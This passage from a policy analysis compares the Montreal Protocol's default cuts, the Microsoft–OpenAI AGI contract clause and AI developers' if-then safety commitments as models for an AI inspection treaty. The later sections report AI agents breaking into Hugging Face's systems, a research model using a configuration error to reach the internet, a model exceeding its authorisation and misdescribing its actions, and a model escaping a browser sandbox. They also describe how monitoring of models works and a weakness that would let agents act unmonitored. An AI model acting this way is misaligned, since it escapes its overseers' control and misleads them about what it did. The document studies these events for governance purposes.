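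According to the National Security Archive's *Ronald Reagan Climate Hero* (2024), the EPA and the State Department argued that a treaty with only the 20% cut would in some ways be "worse than no treaty at all", because it would give a false sense that governments had done enough. The fast-expecting state in the worked example takes the same view of light inspection. But the government's own economists expected most of the benefit to come from the freeze and the 20% cut. They estimated that these two steps would prevent about 993,000 American deaths from skin cancer among people alive then or born by 2075, and that the further cut would prevent another 79,000. They still thought the further cut was worth its cost.

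Reagan sided with the two agencies. On 25 June, he instructed the delegation to seek both cuts, with each taking effect automatically unless two-thirds of the parties voted to reverse it (White House, 1987).

### The terms of the 1987 treaty

Governments adopted the protocol on 16 September 1987, and it entered into force on 1 January 1989. The table lists its limits on CFCs, taken from the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990).

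| Step | Limit on yearly consumption | Starts | Special vote to cancel it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze | 1986 level | July 1989 | None |
| First cut | 80% of 1986 level | July 1993 | None |
| Second cut | 50% of 1986 level | July 1998 | Two-thirds of parties voting, with two-thirds of consumption |

Production had similar limits, with an extra allowance for supplying developing countries. The treaty froze halons but did not cut them. Developing countries that used few CFCs could delay each step by ten years, and a clause on unfinished plants let the Soviet Union complete the ones it was building. Parties also had to stop importing the chemicals from countries outside the treaty, which gave governments with doubts another reason to join.

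The consumption requirement made the second cut hard to cancel, because countries with just over a third of the parties' consumption could block cancellation even if every other party wanted it. The United States consumed about 30% of the world total, according to a State Department paper on ratification. If the parties accounted for less than 90% of world consumption, the United States would have had more than a third of the parties' total and could have blocked cancellation alone.

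An earlier version, the UN Environment Programme's *Seventh Revised Draft Protocol* (July 1987), required countries voting to cancel the cuts to represent only half of consumption and to decide within four years of the treaty's entry into force. The final text raised the requirement to two-thirds and dropped the deadline. States that doubted the need for the cuts then needed a broader coalition, but they could wait for most of a decade's research before trying to build one.

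Article 6 set a timetable for that research. The parties had to assess the limits in 1990 and at least every four years after that, using current science, technology and economics. They had to convene expert panels at least a year before each assessment, and the panels had a year to report. Any decision to cancel the second cut had to take the assessments into account. The July draft had provided only for a panel of scientists, but the final text added experts on technology and economics, so a lack of affordable substitutes could also have been a reason to cancel the cut.

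The parties could use the same assessments to tighten the limits. They had to try for consensus first. If that failed, two-thirds of the parties voting could decide, provided they represented at least half of consumption. The decision bound every party, including those that had voted against it, normally six months after official notice. The July draft had left unclear whether a majority could bind a country that disagreed. The parties could tighten limits this way only for chemicals already listed in the treaty, and adding new ones required a different procedure.

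### What happened when the evidence arrived

On the day governments adopted the protocol, a research plane flew from Chile into the ozone hole. It measured chlorine monoxide, a compound that forms when chlorine attacks ozone, at about 500 times its normal level, according to the trade magazine C&EN (1988). Ozone fell sharply as chlorine monoxide rose. By the end of the expedition in October, its findings pointed to chlorine compounds as the main cause of the hole.

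In March 1988 the Ozone Trends Panel, a group of scientists who had re-examined the conflicting measurements, announced that the Northern Hemisphere had lost 1.7% to 3% of its ozone. These figures come from *Additional Dates of Interest*, a timeline from the New Jersey Institute of Technology. According to the panel's report, held by the American atmospheric agency NOAA, models had predicted a small decrease between 1969 and 1986, as little as 0.5% at northern middle latitudes. A loss of a few per cent matters because the EPA expected every 1% of ozone lost to cause 1% to 2% more cases of melanoma, the most dangerous common skin cancer.

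The same month, the chairman of DuPont, a leading CFC manufacturer, refused three senators' request to stop making the chemicals. Within weeks, the company said it would phase them out. In September, before the treaty entered into force, Thomas called for a complete phase-out, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1988).

The parties agreed to adjust the protocol at their London meeting in June 1990. They would end all production and consumption of CFCs by 2000, according to a chronology by the WMO, the UN's weather agency. They also set a 50% cut in halons for 1995, according to the text reproduced by the Marine Mammal Commission. The adjustments took effect in March 1991. The parties made further adjustments under the same rule in 1992, according to a United Nations handbook. They never voted to cancel the protocol's second cut.

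The London meeting showed that states could use the treaty to respond to alarming evidence, but not what they would have done if the evidence had been reassuring. The most worried countries might have accepted cancelling the cuts, or they might have used their share of consumption to block the cancellation.

### Why the same default could suit both sides

Governments that doubted the second cut was needed could agree to it because they expected the assessments to show that it was unnecessary, while those more worried about ozone loss could accept a long delay because the cut would take effect without further action by the parties.

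To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a doubtful government sees a 60% chance that the evidence will persuade enough parties to cancel the cut, a 15% chance that it will persuade a majority to support it, and a 25% chance that it will do neither. A worried government puts these chances at 10%, 65% and 25%. If the cut goes ahead unless the parties cancel it, the doubtful government puts the chance of a cut at 40% and the worried one puts it at 90%. If the cut needs a majority vote instead, their estimates are 15% and 65%. Both governments therefore think that making the cut the default raises its chance by 25 percentage points, because it then goes ahead even if the evidence is inconclusive. In return, the worried government accepts the later date.

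The record only partly supports this explanation. In Washington, the agencies that doubted the second cut did not accept the default, and Reagan overruled them. The evidence from Europe is better. George Shultz, the secretary of state, wrote in June 1987 that the European Community had proposed an automatic 20% cut and had agreed in May to consider a further 30%. His letter is attached to a briefing by Benedick (1987), in *Domestic Policy Council Meeting on Protocol to Control Ozone-Depleting Chemicals*. But American diplomats had also been pressing foreign governments for months, and according to the briefing, Japan and West Germany had reconsidered their positions partly as a result.

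The default also affected how expensive the cut would be. A panel of chemists, engineers and toxicologists told the EPA that the main obstacle to new chemicals was the lack of a market for them. DuPont expected to charge $2 to $4 a pound for a replacement for CFC-12. CFC-12 itself cost about 70 cents, and few customers would pay more while it remained plentiful. The panel thought regulation could bring the replacements to market within six years. Thomas therefore wanted firm cuts that the parties could reverse only because of new information. If the cut had depended on a future vote in favour, companies would have had less reason to invest in substitutes, and the parties might then have rejected the cut because there were none.

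### How well the comparison fits AI

An AI treaty could copy the Montreal Protocol by starting intrusive inspection on a fixed date unless the parties agreed that the evidence had made it unnecessary. Like the fixed date in the naval gun clause, this would avoid many of the problems with triggers based on AI capabilities. One draft AI agreement already borrows from the Vienna Convention, the 1985 treaty under which governments negotiated the protocol.

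The vote is harder to copy. A two-thirds majority of two states is both of them, so either could block a cancellation. If the fast-expecting state would never agree to cancel, the slow-expecting state would face a false-alarm rate of 100%, twice the most it would accept in the worked example. A distant date would reduce the treaty's burden on the slow-expecting state but leave the fast-expecting state exposed for longer. It might help to bring in other countries, or to give the decision to an independent panel whose members both states trusted.

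Speed is a bigger problem. The London decisions took effect three years after the Ozone Trends Panel's announcement. Governments could wait that long because ozone loss builds up over decades, but a fast AI takeoff could begin and end between two scheduled assessments. The part of the bargain that the protocol delayed would also prevent only about 7% of the deaths, by the American economists' estimate. An AI treaty would delay intrusive inspection, so the state that expects a fast takeoff would be putting off most of its protection.

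Governments bargained over the military uses of CFCs. The US Defense Department wanted to exclude CFC-113, a solvent, from the automatic 20% cut because it had defence uses with no available substitute. American negotiators would accept only a freeze on halons, which were used in fire extinguishers, for a similar reason, according to the State Department's *Domestic Policy Council Proposed Guidance for Ozone Protocol Negotiations*. Defence ministries wanted gentler rules for these chemicals even though no country could have dominated its rivals by making them secretly, so they will surely want gentler rules for AI.

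A state that gives up a powerful AI system may also have no comparable replacement. The closest parallel to substitute chemicals is probably better inspection technology. A firm date for intrusive inspections would give governments a reason to fund methods that reveal fewer secrets, which could make the inspections easier to accept.

The protocol worked without inspectors. Each party reported its own production, imports and exports, and the 1987 text left the procedure for dealing with violations to a later meeting. In 1986 the United States, Japan and the European Community accounted for about 90% of world production and consumption, so most of the industry was in a few places. Large-scale cheating would also eventually show up in scientists' measurements of the chemicals in the air, whereas a secret AI project leaves no such trace.

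## The Microsoft and OpenAI clause that depended on artificial general intelligence

The Montreal Protocol used dates and votes as triggers, but a 2019 contract between Microsoft and OpenAI used AI capability. Microsoft could use and sell OpenAI's technology only until OpenAI built *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), a loose term for AI that equals or surpasses people at a wide range of tasks. The companies had to agree on what would count as AGI and who would decide whether OpenAI had built it. They changed their answer at least twice and dropped the clause in April 2026, before OpenAI had declared AGI.

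### What each company expected

OpenAI announced in July 2019 that it would raise money by licensing some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them. Microsoft invested $1 billion that year. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) collects the announcement and later statements. The early agreements gave Microsoft no interest in anything OpenAI made after AGI, according to Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v. Altman day 9* (2026), a report from a later trial.

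Accounts differ on whether Microsoft would also have lost the models it already had. Willison describes all its commercial rights as lapsing, while TechRepublic's *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance* says it could have kept using existing models and risked losing only later ones. The phrase "pre-AGI technologies" fits TechRepublic's account better. TechRepublic also reports that OpenAI's board had sole authority to declare AGI.

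Microsoft's executives had few reservations about the clause in 2019, because industry insiders thought AGI was a fantasy, according to The Information's *OpenAI and Microsoft Duel Over AGI in High-Stakes Negotiation*. OpenAI took the idea seriously enough to warn investors in its 2018 term sheet that it might be "difficult to know what role money will play in a post-AGI world". The warning appears in techyes' *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026), a copy of The Verge's list of trial exhibits.

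This looks like a contingent agreement of the kind Lax and Sebenius describe. As an invented example, suppose the rights to OpenAI's technology after AGI were worth $50 billion. If OpenAI saw a 20% chance of AGI during the contract and Microsoft saw a 1% chance, OpenAI would value keeping those rights at $10 billion, while Microsoft would expect to lose only $0.5 billion by giving them up. The press account shows only that Microsoft was not worried, so the claim that the companies made this trade deliberately is an inference.

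### A definition, then a sum of money

The wording of the 2019 contract became public through Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, its chief executive Sam Altman and Microsoft. Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and later left, claimed that the company had abandoned its charitable mission. The judge ordered the lawyers to publish each day's exhibits by 3 p.m., according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Pretrial Order No 1 in Musk v. Altman* (2026).

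One exhibit was the 36-page contract. It defines AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work", according to techyes' *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026), which is also a copy of a Verge post. OpenAI had used almost the same words in its 2018 Charter, a statement of principles.

That sentence works well as a statement of purpose but badly as a trigger, because it is unclear whether "most" work means most jobs, hours or wages. If desk work took 45% of the hours in an economy and earned 60% of the wages, an AI that could do all of it would meet the definition by wages but not by hours. It is also unclear whether AI must already be doing the work or only be able to do it. Musk's complaint, published as Courthouse News' *Musk v. Altman complaint* (2024), describes AGI as a machine with intelligence "for a wide variety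 of tasks like a human", which is probably an easier standard to meet.

Under a 2023 agreement, AGI would count as achieved only when OpenAI had systems able to generate the maximum total profits its earliest investors could claim, about $100 billion, according to a December 2024 report in The Information that Willison quotes. The report drew on documents that OpenAI had given investors.

A profit test is a poor measure of capability. A company might earn $100 billion from a modest system that sells advertising, or build AGI and make no money from it. The test was also less objective than it looked, because the systems only had to be capable of generating the profits, and somebody would have to judge whether they were. But it protected Microsoft well, because OpenAI could not cut the company off until the technology could at least repay it in full.

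The threshold may also have been rising. In January 2023 Microsoft told its board that it was targeting a return of $92 billion on $13 billion of investment, and that from 2025 this figure would grow by 20% a year on top of inflation, according to California Insider's *Microsoft CEO testifies in Oakland trial, defends partnership with OpenAI*. Four such increases would take it to about $191 billion before inflation. If the profit test followed the target, the profit required to meet the contract's definition of AGI would also have risen each year. It is unclear from public accounts whether the test followed the target.

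TechRepublic instead describes the profit threshold as a second way for Microsoft to lose access, even if the board declared nothing. The Information's version seems more reliable because it cites the documents. In that version the threshold is a necessary condition, which would have made false alarms rarer, whereas an additional trigger would have made them more common.

### Why a sceptic wanted the clause removed

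Microsoft soon had far more to lose. In April 2022, as it prepared to invest another $10 billion, chief executive Satya Nadella wrote in an email that he did not want Microsoft to become IBM while OpenAI became the next Microsoft, a reference to the years when IBM sold personal computers in partnership with a much smaller Microsoft. GeekWire reported the email from the trial, where Nadella also testified that Microsoft had been "taking a massive dependency on OpenAI".

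Piedmont Exedra reports that Microsoft obtained the right to place 20 employees at OpenAI full time, and a say in major decisions that affected its sales. The employees were perhaps the contract's closest equivalent to resident inspectors. They would presumably have helped Microsoft judge whether a claim of AGI was honest, although Piedmont Exedra does not report that this was their purpose.

By 2025 the companies were in conflict over their different expectations about AGI. Altman and other OpenAI executives believed they were close to being able to declare AGI, while Nadella doubted that anyone could reach it, according to people familiar with the matter cited in OODA Loop's *OpenAI Microsoft rift hinges on how smart AI can get*. Even so, it was Microsoft that was pushing to remove the clause.

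A company that thinks AGI will never arrive has little reason to mind losing rights when it does, so Nadella was probably worried about a declaration of AGI rather than AGI itself. Windows Central's *OpenAI won't sever its ties with Microsoft even after declaring AGI* mentions claims that OpenAI planned to escape from Microsoft by releasing a coding agent better than an advanced human programmer and prematurely declaring it AGI. The claims are unconfirmed, and they are hard to reconcile with a $100 billion test that a coding agent would have struggled to pass.

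Even if an AGI declaration was unlikely, the possibility could have given OpenAI some bargaining power, because Microsoft would have given something up to remove the risk. Like the state that expects slow progress in the worked example, Microsoft had the most to fear from a mistaken declaration, so its resistance to the clause did not mean that it secretly expected AGI.

Microsoft had bargaining power too, because OpenAI wanted its support to become a more ordinary for-profit company. Nolan (2025) wrote that OpenAI got its new structure after regulators had approved it and "Microsoft's concerns" had been met.

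### The expert panel of October 2025

The two companies announced their new agreement on 28 October 2025. OpenAI would still be the one to declare AGI, but an independent expert panel would have to verify the claim. OpenAI (2025) listed which rights still depended on the panel and which no longer did.

| Term | If the panel verified AGI | If it never did |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's exclusive licence, and exclusive access for its Azure cloud service to the interface through which other firms' software uses OpenAI's models | Ended | Continued |
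| Microsoft's use of OpenAI's models and products | Until 2032, including models made after AGI | Until 2032 |
| Microsoft's use of OpenAI's confidential research methods | Ended | Until 2030 |
| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft of a share of its revenue | Agreement ended | Agreement continued |

OpenAI would still have gained from an early AGI, because it could have sold through other clouds and stopped sharing revenue, while Microsoft would have gained from a late one. But Microsoft no longer risked losing the models its products ran on, so the panel's verdict mattered much less than the OpenAI board's once had. Microsoft also gained the right to pursue AGI by itself or with others. According to TechRepublic, the old contract had forbidden this if Microsoft used OpenAI's research. If Microsoft used OpenAI's technology for this before AGI was declared, the new agreement limited how much computing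 power it could use.

Microsoft received a stake of about 27% in the restructured company, worth roughly $135 billion. The stake gave the two companies more of a common interest. If AGI freed OpenAI from paying Microsoft $1 billion, Microsoft's shares would still entitle it to about $270 million of what OpenAI saved.

The announcement left out much of what the panel would need. TechRadar asked in *Microsoft says ‘once AGI is declared by OpenAI’ it will be verified* who would sit on the panel, who would choose its members and how they would decide. It was also unclear what the panel would verify. GeekWire reported that the restructuring removed the caps on Microsoft's returns. The $100 billion figure in the reported profit test was the total of such caps. The companies did not say whether that figure still applied or whether the panel would return to the 2019 definition.

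### From "unchanged" to gone in two months

On 27 February 2026 OpenAI announced new funding. Amazon, which competes with Microsoft in cloud computing, planned to invest $50 billion, and OpenAI planned to use large amounts of Amazon's AI chips. In a joint statement the same day, OpenAI and Microsoft said the announcements did not change the terms between them. They also said the contractual definition of AGI and the process for deciding whether OpenAI had achieved it were unchanged. The statement did not include the definition.

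Two months later, on 27 April, the companies announced an amendment. OpenAI would keep paying Microsoft the same percentage of its revenue through 2030, but "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" and up to a total cap, according to OpenAI (2026). Microsoft would keep its licence to models and products through 2032, but the licence would no longer be exclusive. OpenAI could sell through any cloud provider, and Microsoft would stop paying OpenAI a share of its own revenue.

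Axios' *OpenAI loosens Microsoft ties as Musk trial begins* (2026) puts the share of revenue OpenAI pays Microsoft at 20%. Mint's *OpenAI and Microsoft cap revenue-sharing payments at $38 billion* cites a report by The Information, which Reuters could not immediately verify, that the payments are capped at $38 billion. At 20%, OpenAI would reach that cap after $190 billion of revenue.

The April announcement does not mention AGI. Willison, The Verge and The Decoder, in *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal*, all inferred that the clause no longer applies, and the phrase about technology progress is hard to read any other way. The announcement also does not mention the confidential research methods, which Microsoft was to lose in 2030 or when the panel verified AGI, whichever came first, so the AGI trigger may still apply to them.

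The amendment protected each company against the outcome it had most reason to fear. Microsoft would still receive its payments if AGI came early, and OpenAI would stop paying in 2030 at the latest, even if AGI came later. Under the earlier terms, OpenAI would have had to keep paying until the panel verified AGI.

### Did the clause fail because nobody could define AGI?

The history gives some support to this explanation. The companies reportedly moved from a phrase about human work to a sum of money and then to a panel, which suggests that neither of the first two satisfied them. The Daily Star's *OpenAI’s AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract* reports that Nadella has called claims of AGI "senseless benchmark hacking" and proposed 10% growth in the world economy as the real test. Partners whose leaders disagreed this much about the term would have struggled to apply it.

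But the definition was just as vague in February 2026, when both companies reaffirmed it, as in April, when they dropped the clause. The commercial situation had changed more. OpenAI needed to be able to sell through Amazon, and Directions on Microsoft (2026) says Microsoft had hinted that it might dispute the Amazon deal. The Daily Upside's *OpenAI Ties Up Loose Ends as Wall Street Awaits IPO* reported that the amendment cleared the way for Amazon's $50 billion and linked it to OpenAI's expected initial public offering. The companies themselves said they wanted simplicity, flexibility and certainty.

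Two of the rights that were to end with AGI were exclusive rights. Microsoft gave up both in April, regardless of whether AGI was ever achieved, which also removed much of the clause's purpose.

The Daily Star, citing The Information, reports that Amazon's investment in OpenAI could also depend on whether OpenAI goes public or achieves AGI. If that report is right, OpenAI and Amazon accepted AGI as a trigger in the same year that Microsoft gave it up. The vagueness of AGI would have mattered less in the Amazon deal because going public was an alternative trigger, and anyone can tell whether a company has done that.

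The commercial explanation therefore fits the timing better, but it does not fully explain why the companies changed the revenue share. They could have opened up cloud sales and left the payments to run until AGI. The vagueness probably did matter here, because people buying OpenAI's shares would want to know how long it would owe a fifth of its revenue, and nobody could tell them when a panel would verify AGI. Neither company has publicly given this as the reason.

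### What a court changes

If OpenAI had declared AGI in bad faith, Microsoft could have sued, and a judge could have made both companies hand over their records. Musk's case brought private emails and slide decks into the open, among more than 200 documents that GeekWire reviewed. No court could make Washington or Beijing publish its AI plans, so a state that suspected the other of triggering a treaty provision in bad faith would have to rely on its own intelligence or on whatever access the treaty gave it.

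Companies also have more ways to compensate each other than states do. Microsoft could accept weaker rights more easily because it owned over a quarter of OpenAI and would profit from OpenAI's success. A state has no comparable way to share in its rival's military power. Two companies can also rewrite a contract within months, as Microsoft and OpenAI did, while a treaty amendment may need approval from legislatures that were unenthusiastic about the original treaty.

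OpenAI stood to gain from declaring AGI, so Microsoft had to worry that it would do so too soon. In an inspection treaty, the greater worry is that a state will hide its lead. The 2025 panel could act only after OpenAI claimed AGI, but a treaty's judge, however the states chose it, would need the power to start an inquiry even if no state had claimed a lead.

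## What AI developers did when their own danger thresholds were reached

OpenAI never declared AGI, so nobody knows how its clause with Microsoft would have worked if it had. Developers have also set triggers for themselves by publicly promising to take precautions once a model becomes dangerous enough. OpenAI and Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, have since had to decide whether a model had reached such a threshold.

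### The general form of the promise

An *if-then commitment* is a developer's promise to have specified safeguards in place if its AI model has a specified dangerous capability. If the safeguards are not ready, the developer will delay releasing the model or even building it. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, gave it this general form in two papers for the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy think tank. Transformer, a publication about AI policy, also credits the idea to the researcher Paul Christiano, the British government and METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems.

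Karnofsky's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024) uses "tripwire" to mean a dangerous capability that triggers a commitment to specific safeguards. Its main example is a model that could talk a malicious person through making a chemical or biological weapon. The developer could release the model only if determined users would reliably fail to get that advice, and could store it only where terrorists were very unlikely to steal it. A developer that could not store the model that securely should not keep it at all, which probably means pausing development at the first warning signs.

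Karnofsky suggests that such a promise could appeal both to people who expect the capability at any moment and to people who think it is decades away. The first group expects safeguards soon, and the second expects the promise to require little more than running some tests. The conditional inspection clause relies on the same reasoning, but one company can make an if-then commitment alone, without getting anything in return. His second paper, *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (2024), sets aside enforcement, transparency and accountability, which would take up much of a treaty negotiation.

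Developers cannot ask volunteers to build a real weapon, so they mostly use easier tests, such as questions about biology. A model that fails an easy test is very unlikely to be dangerous, but one that passes may still be harmless. As an invented example, suppose that one new model in five is dangerous, and that 95% of dangerous models and 40% of harmless ones pass the test. Failing would lower the chance that a model is dangerous from 20% to 2%, while passing would raise it only to 37%. Once models improve enough to pass all the easy tests, a developer can no longer show that they are safe, even though it has not shown that they are dangerous.

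To deal with this, Karnofsky proposes "limit evals", the hardest tests a developer could practically run. A model might have to guide an amateur through a harmless task as difficult as making a weapon. If it succeeded, the developer should assume it may well have the dangerous capability, and act accordingly. The trigger is met when the developer can no longer rule out the danger. Such a rule would suit the state that expects fast AI progress, because that state most fears missing a real danger.

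### Anthropic acts without waiting for proof

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy grouped its safeguards into numbered AI Safety Levels. Level 3 was for models that could substantially increase the risk of a catastrophe such as a biological attack. It required strong measures against misuse, and security good enough that criminals and other non-state attackers would be unlikely to steal the model.

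Anthropic first applied its AI Safety Level 3 protections on 22 May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. In its announcement, *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, it called the step precautionary. It had not established that the model had crossed the threshold but, unlike with every earlier model, it could not clearly rule this out.

Anthropic itself judged whether the threshold had been reached, acted while still unsure, and put the promised safeguards into effect. It gave up little by acting early, because it could still sell the model that day. Preparation also helped. Carnegie Endowment quotes Anthropic as saying that several of its teams had greatly increased their hiring to have the level 3 measures ready in time.

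Anthropic had relaxed one requirement only eight days earlier, in a revision dated 14 May. Level 3 security no longer had to stop theft by certain insiders, including employees with access to the systems that handle a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The change was narrow, and trusted employees are among the hardest thieves to stop, but the timing makes it look as if the company adjusted the standard to what it could meet.

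### The end of the pledge to pause

Anthropic also used to promise in its policy that it would pause training or release whenever it needed more time to put the required safeguards in place. It dropped this promise in a rewritten policy that took effect on 24 February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic apparently never had to act on the promise before dropping it, just as the payments for seabed mining were dropped before anyone had to make them.

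A developer that pauses alone bears all the disadvantages of pausing, and may barely reduce the danger if its rivals carry on. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) therefore allows the company to lower its own safeguard requirements if it can rigorously confirm that another developer has released a comparably dangerous model without similar protection. OpenAI must announce the change, judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and remain more protective than the other developer. Article 25 of the 1936 naval treaty worked in a similar way.

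Both companies therefore made their precautions depend partly on what competitors do. An AI treaty would have the advantage of binding the main competitor too. If developers drop their promises because they fear falling behind, a promise that both sides make should be easier to keep, provided each can check on the other.

### What OpenAI promised to do at the Critical level

The 2025 framework covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. It sets two thresholds for each, High and Critical. A model that reaches High needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development, because it could do severe harm even if it is never released.

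OpenAI classes a model as Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected real-world systems without human help. A model is also Critical if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI promised to "halt further development" until it had specified adequate safeguards and security standards for Critical models.

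The default was strict, but OpenAI could end a halt by writing the standards it had not yet set. The critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* pointed out that OpenAI had not yet specified how it would respond to Critical models. OpenAI said it expected to update the framework before any of its models became Critical.

The judges all worked for OpenAI or sat on its board. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff, reviews the test results and recommends safeguards. The company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions. The Financial Times reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026).

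OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI that improves itself covers the full automation of AI research, which is what a state expecting a fast takeoff fears most. Karnofsky's list of tripwires includes a similar capability. OpenAI's framework gives two signs of full automation. The first is an AI agent that outperforms human research scientists. The second is progress at five times the 2024 rate for several months, so that an advance like the one from o1 to o3 takes about four weeks. The second sign would make a poor treaty trigger, because OpenAI could make three such advances in three months before that sign appeared.

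### Astra, from doubt to release

The table covers OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra from the first warning to its release in 2026. The dates up to 1 September come from OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and *Path to Astra* (2026). The launch terms come from The Stack.

| Date | What OpenAI concluded or announced | What it did |
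|---|---|---|
| 7 August | It could not rule out that Astra was Critical in cybersecurity | Paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls |
| 18 August | It would revise its framework | Kept its largest planned training run on hold, after a two-week pause in some other training |
| 28 August | New safety and security requirements were in place | Restarted the large training run |
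| 1 September | Astra was Critical, and its safeguards were sufficient for release | Prepared to release it |
| 3 September | Paying subscribers would get access within days | Released it to a limited set of organisations |

OpenAI acted in August while still unsure whether its danger threshold had been reached, as Anthropic had in 2025. Based on a few days of test results and the opinions of experts, it concluded there was cause for concern and announced this the next day.

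By September OpenAI had more evidence. Astra scored 100% on a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, but OpenAI worried that the model might have seen some of the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. Astra did much better than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two flaws nobody had reported. In work led by experts, Astra also broke out of a well-protected browser to run commands on the host computer, and took full control of a well-protected operating system from an ordinary user's account.

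These results are alarming, but they do not prove that Astra met the definition. The definition refers to "many" well-protected systems, and OpenAI described its strongest results for one browser and one operating system, so it had to judge that Astra could do the same elsewhere. The framework allows this because it requires the company to weigh all the available evidence rather than rely on a single score. A treaty's judge would probably have to do the same, and a state that disliked the verdict would have many grounds to dispute it.

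OpenAI also had a stake in whether Astra was rated Critical. The rating brought extra costs and delays, but it signaled to customers that the model was exceptionally capable. A state hiding a lead from its rival would lack this incentive to be candid.

### How much of the promised halt took place

OpenAI continued some training and testing of Astra in August where the work met the new security requirements, but a significant number of projects were still waiting on 18 August. Whether this broke the promise depends on when its trigger condition was met.

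If OpenAI's commitment to halt development took effect only when the company designated Astra as Critical, on 1 September, it did not have to halt, because it judged the safeguards sufficient in the same post. If the commitment took effect on 7 August, when OpenAI could no longer rule out the danger, all development should have stopped until the company had specified standards for a Critical model. OpenAI could reply that its new security requirements were those standards, but it was still defining and introducing them while some of the work continued.

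The framework separately requires extra safeguards during development for models that OpenAI expects to become Critical, and OpenAI added them. From 7 August it monitored every use of Astra with software tools, including uses outside training and testing. If a monitor detects a likely breach of an important security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. Otherwise, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI estimated that monitoring added about 20% to the computing cost of running the monitored models.

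The longer pauses are harder to attribute to the threshold. In July, AI agents from OpenAI had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of the agents' hacking ability. Astra was not involved. OpenAI later said it paused training for two weeks after the break-in so that it could improve the security of its training systems. On 18 August it said the break-in and the evidence about Astra had together made this work more urgent. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), the company stressed that its new measures were not simply a reaction to the break-in. It is therefore impossible to say how much OpenAI would have paused if Astra had crossed the threshold but the break-in had not happened.

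OpenAI's trigger stayed the same, since the company used the 2025 definition of Critical in September, but what would happen once a model reached it remained unsettled. OpenAI had expected to update its framework before any model became Critical, yet on 18 August, when Astra may already have been Critical, it was still promising to do so. Axios reported that the company was rewriting the framework because its models were approaching or reaching the critical thresholds. A treaty that left its inspection rules for later might run into the same difficulty, and the two states would then have to agree on those rules in a crisis.

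Anyone with a paid subscription would be able to use Astra within days, so the main limits were on what it would do. At first, only a small group of testers could use its most advanced cybersecurity abilities. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to trick the model into helping with hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI relied on other safeguards, such as automatic filters, to catch the rest, and decided for itself that these measures were enough.

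The framework's lower threshold provided some warning. In February 2026, OpenAI released the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity, about seven months before it called Astra Critical. That was enough time for a company to improve its safeguards, but governments would struggle to negotiate inspection rules that quickly.

### A model that OpenAI shelved without naming a threshold

On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The company had planned to launch it in October. In tests the model tended to exceed its authorisation without checking first, and sometimes described its actions inaccurately (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

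Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained the decision in terms of this behaviour and named no capability threshold, so it seems to have been a separate judgment. The framework may still have influenced it, because OpenAI can show that a powerful model's safeguards are adequate by showing that the model reliably follows instructions. But OpenAI did not present the decision as required by the framework.

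Less than four weeks earlier, OpenAI had described GPT-6 Astra as better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. The next model fell short in the same respect. A good result for one model may be a poor guide to its successor, so a treaty that relied on such tests would have to require them for every new model.

OpenAI gave up a planned release in this case, but did not do so when Astra crossed a published threshold. Developers may sometimes be more cautious than their written rules require. A rival state could not rely on this extra caution, because it would have no grounds for complaint if the developer released the model.

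### A pause that ended before outsiders knew

OpenAI also paused training of its most capable models in September because a research model had used a configuration error to get limited internet access. The two-week pause was likewise a response to an incident. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October but did not disclose this until 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI set its own test for resuming. It had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and fixed the flaws they found.

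The day before that disclosure, METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, published the results of a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems. They found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to take hundreds of actions without being monitored. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

The review shows that a company will let outsiders look for weaknesses in its safeguards and that they can find serious ones, but not that they can make the company wait until they have checked the repairs. Under a treaty, a state that discovered three weeks late that its rival had resumed training might have lost most of its warning time.

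### Promises with no one on the other side

Anthropic and OpenAI made these promises to the public, which gave nothing specific in return and had no contract to enforce. Microsoft could have sued over the AGI clause, but no other party had a comparable right to demand a halt to Astra's development. Anthropic also needed no one's consent to drop its pledge to pause.

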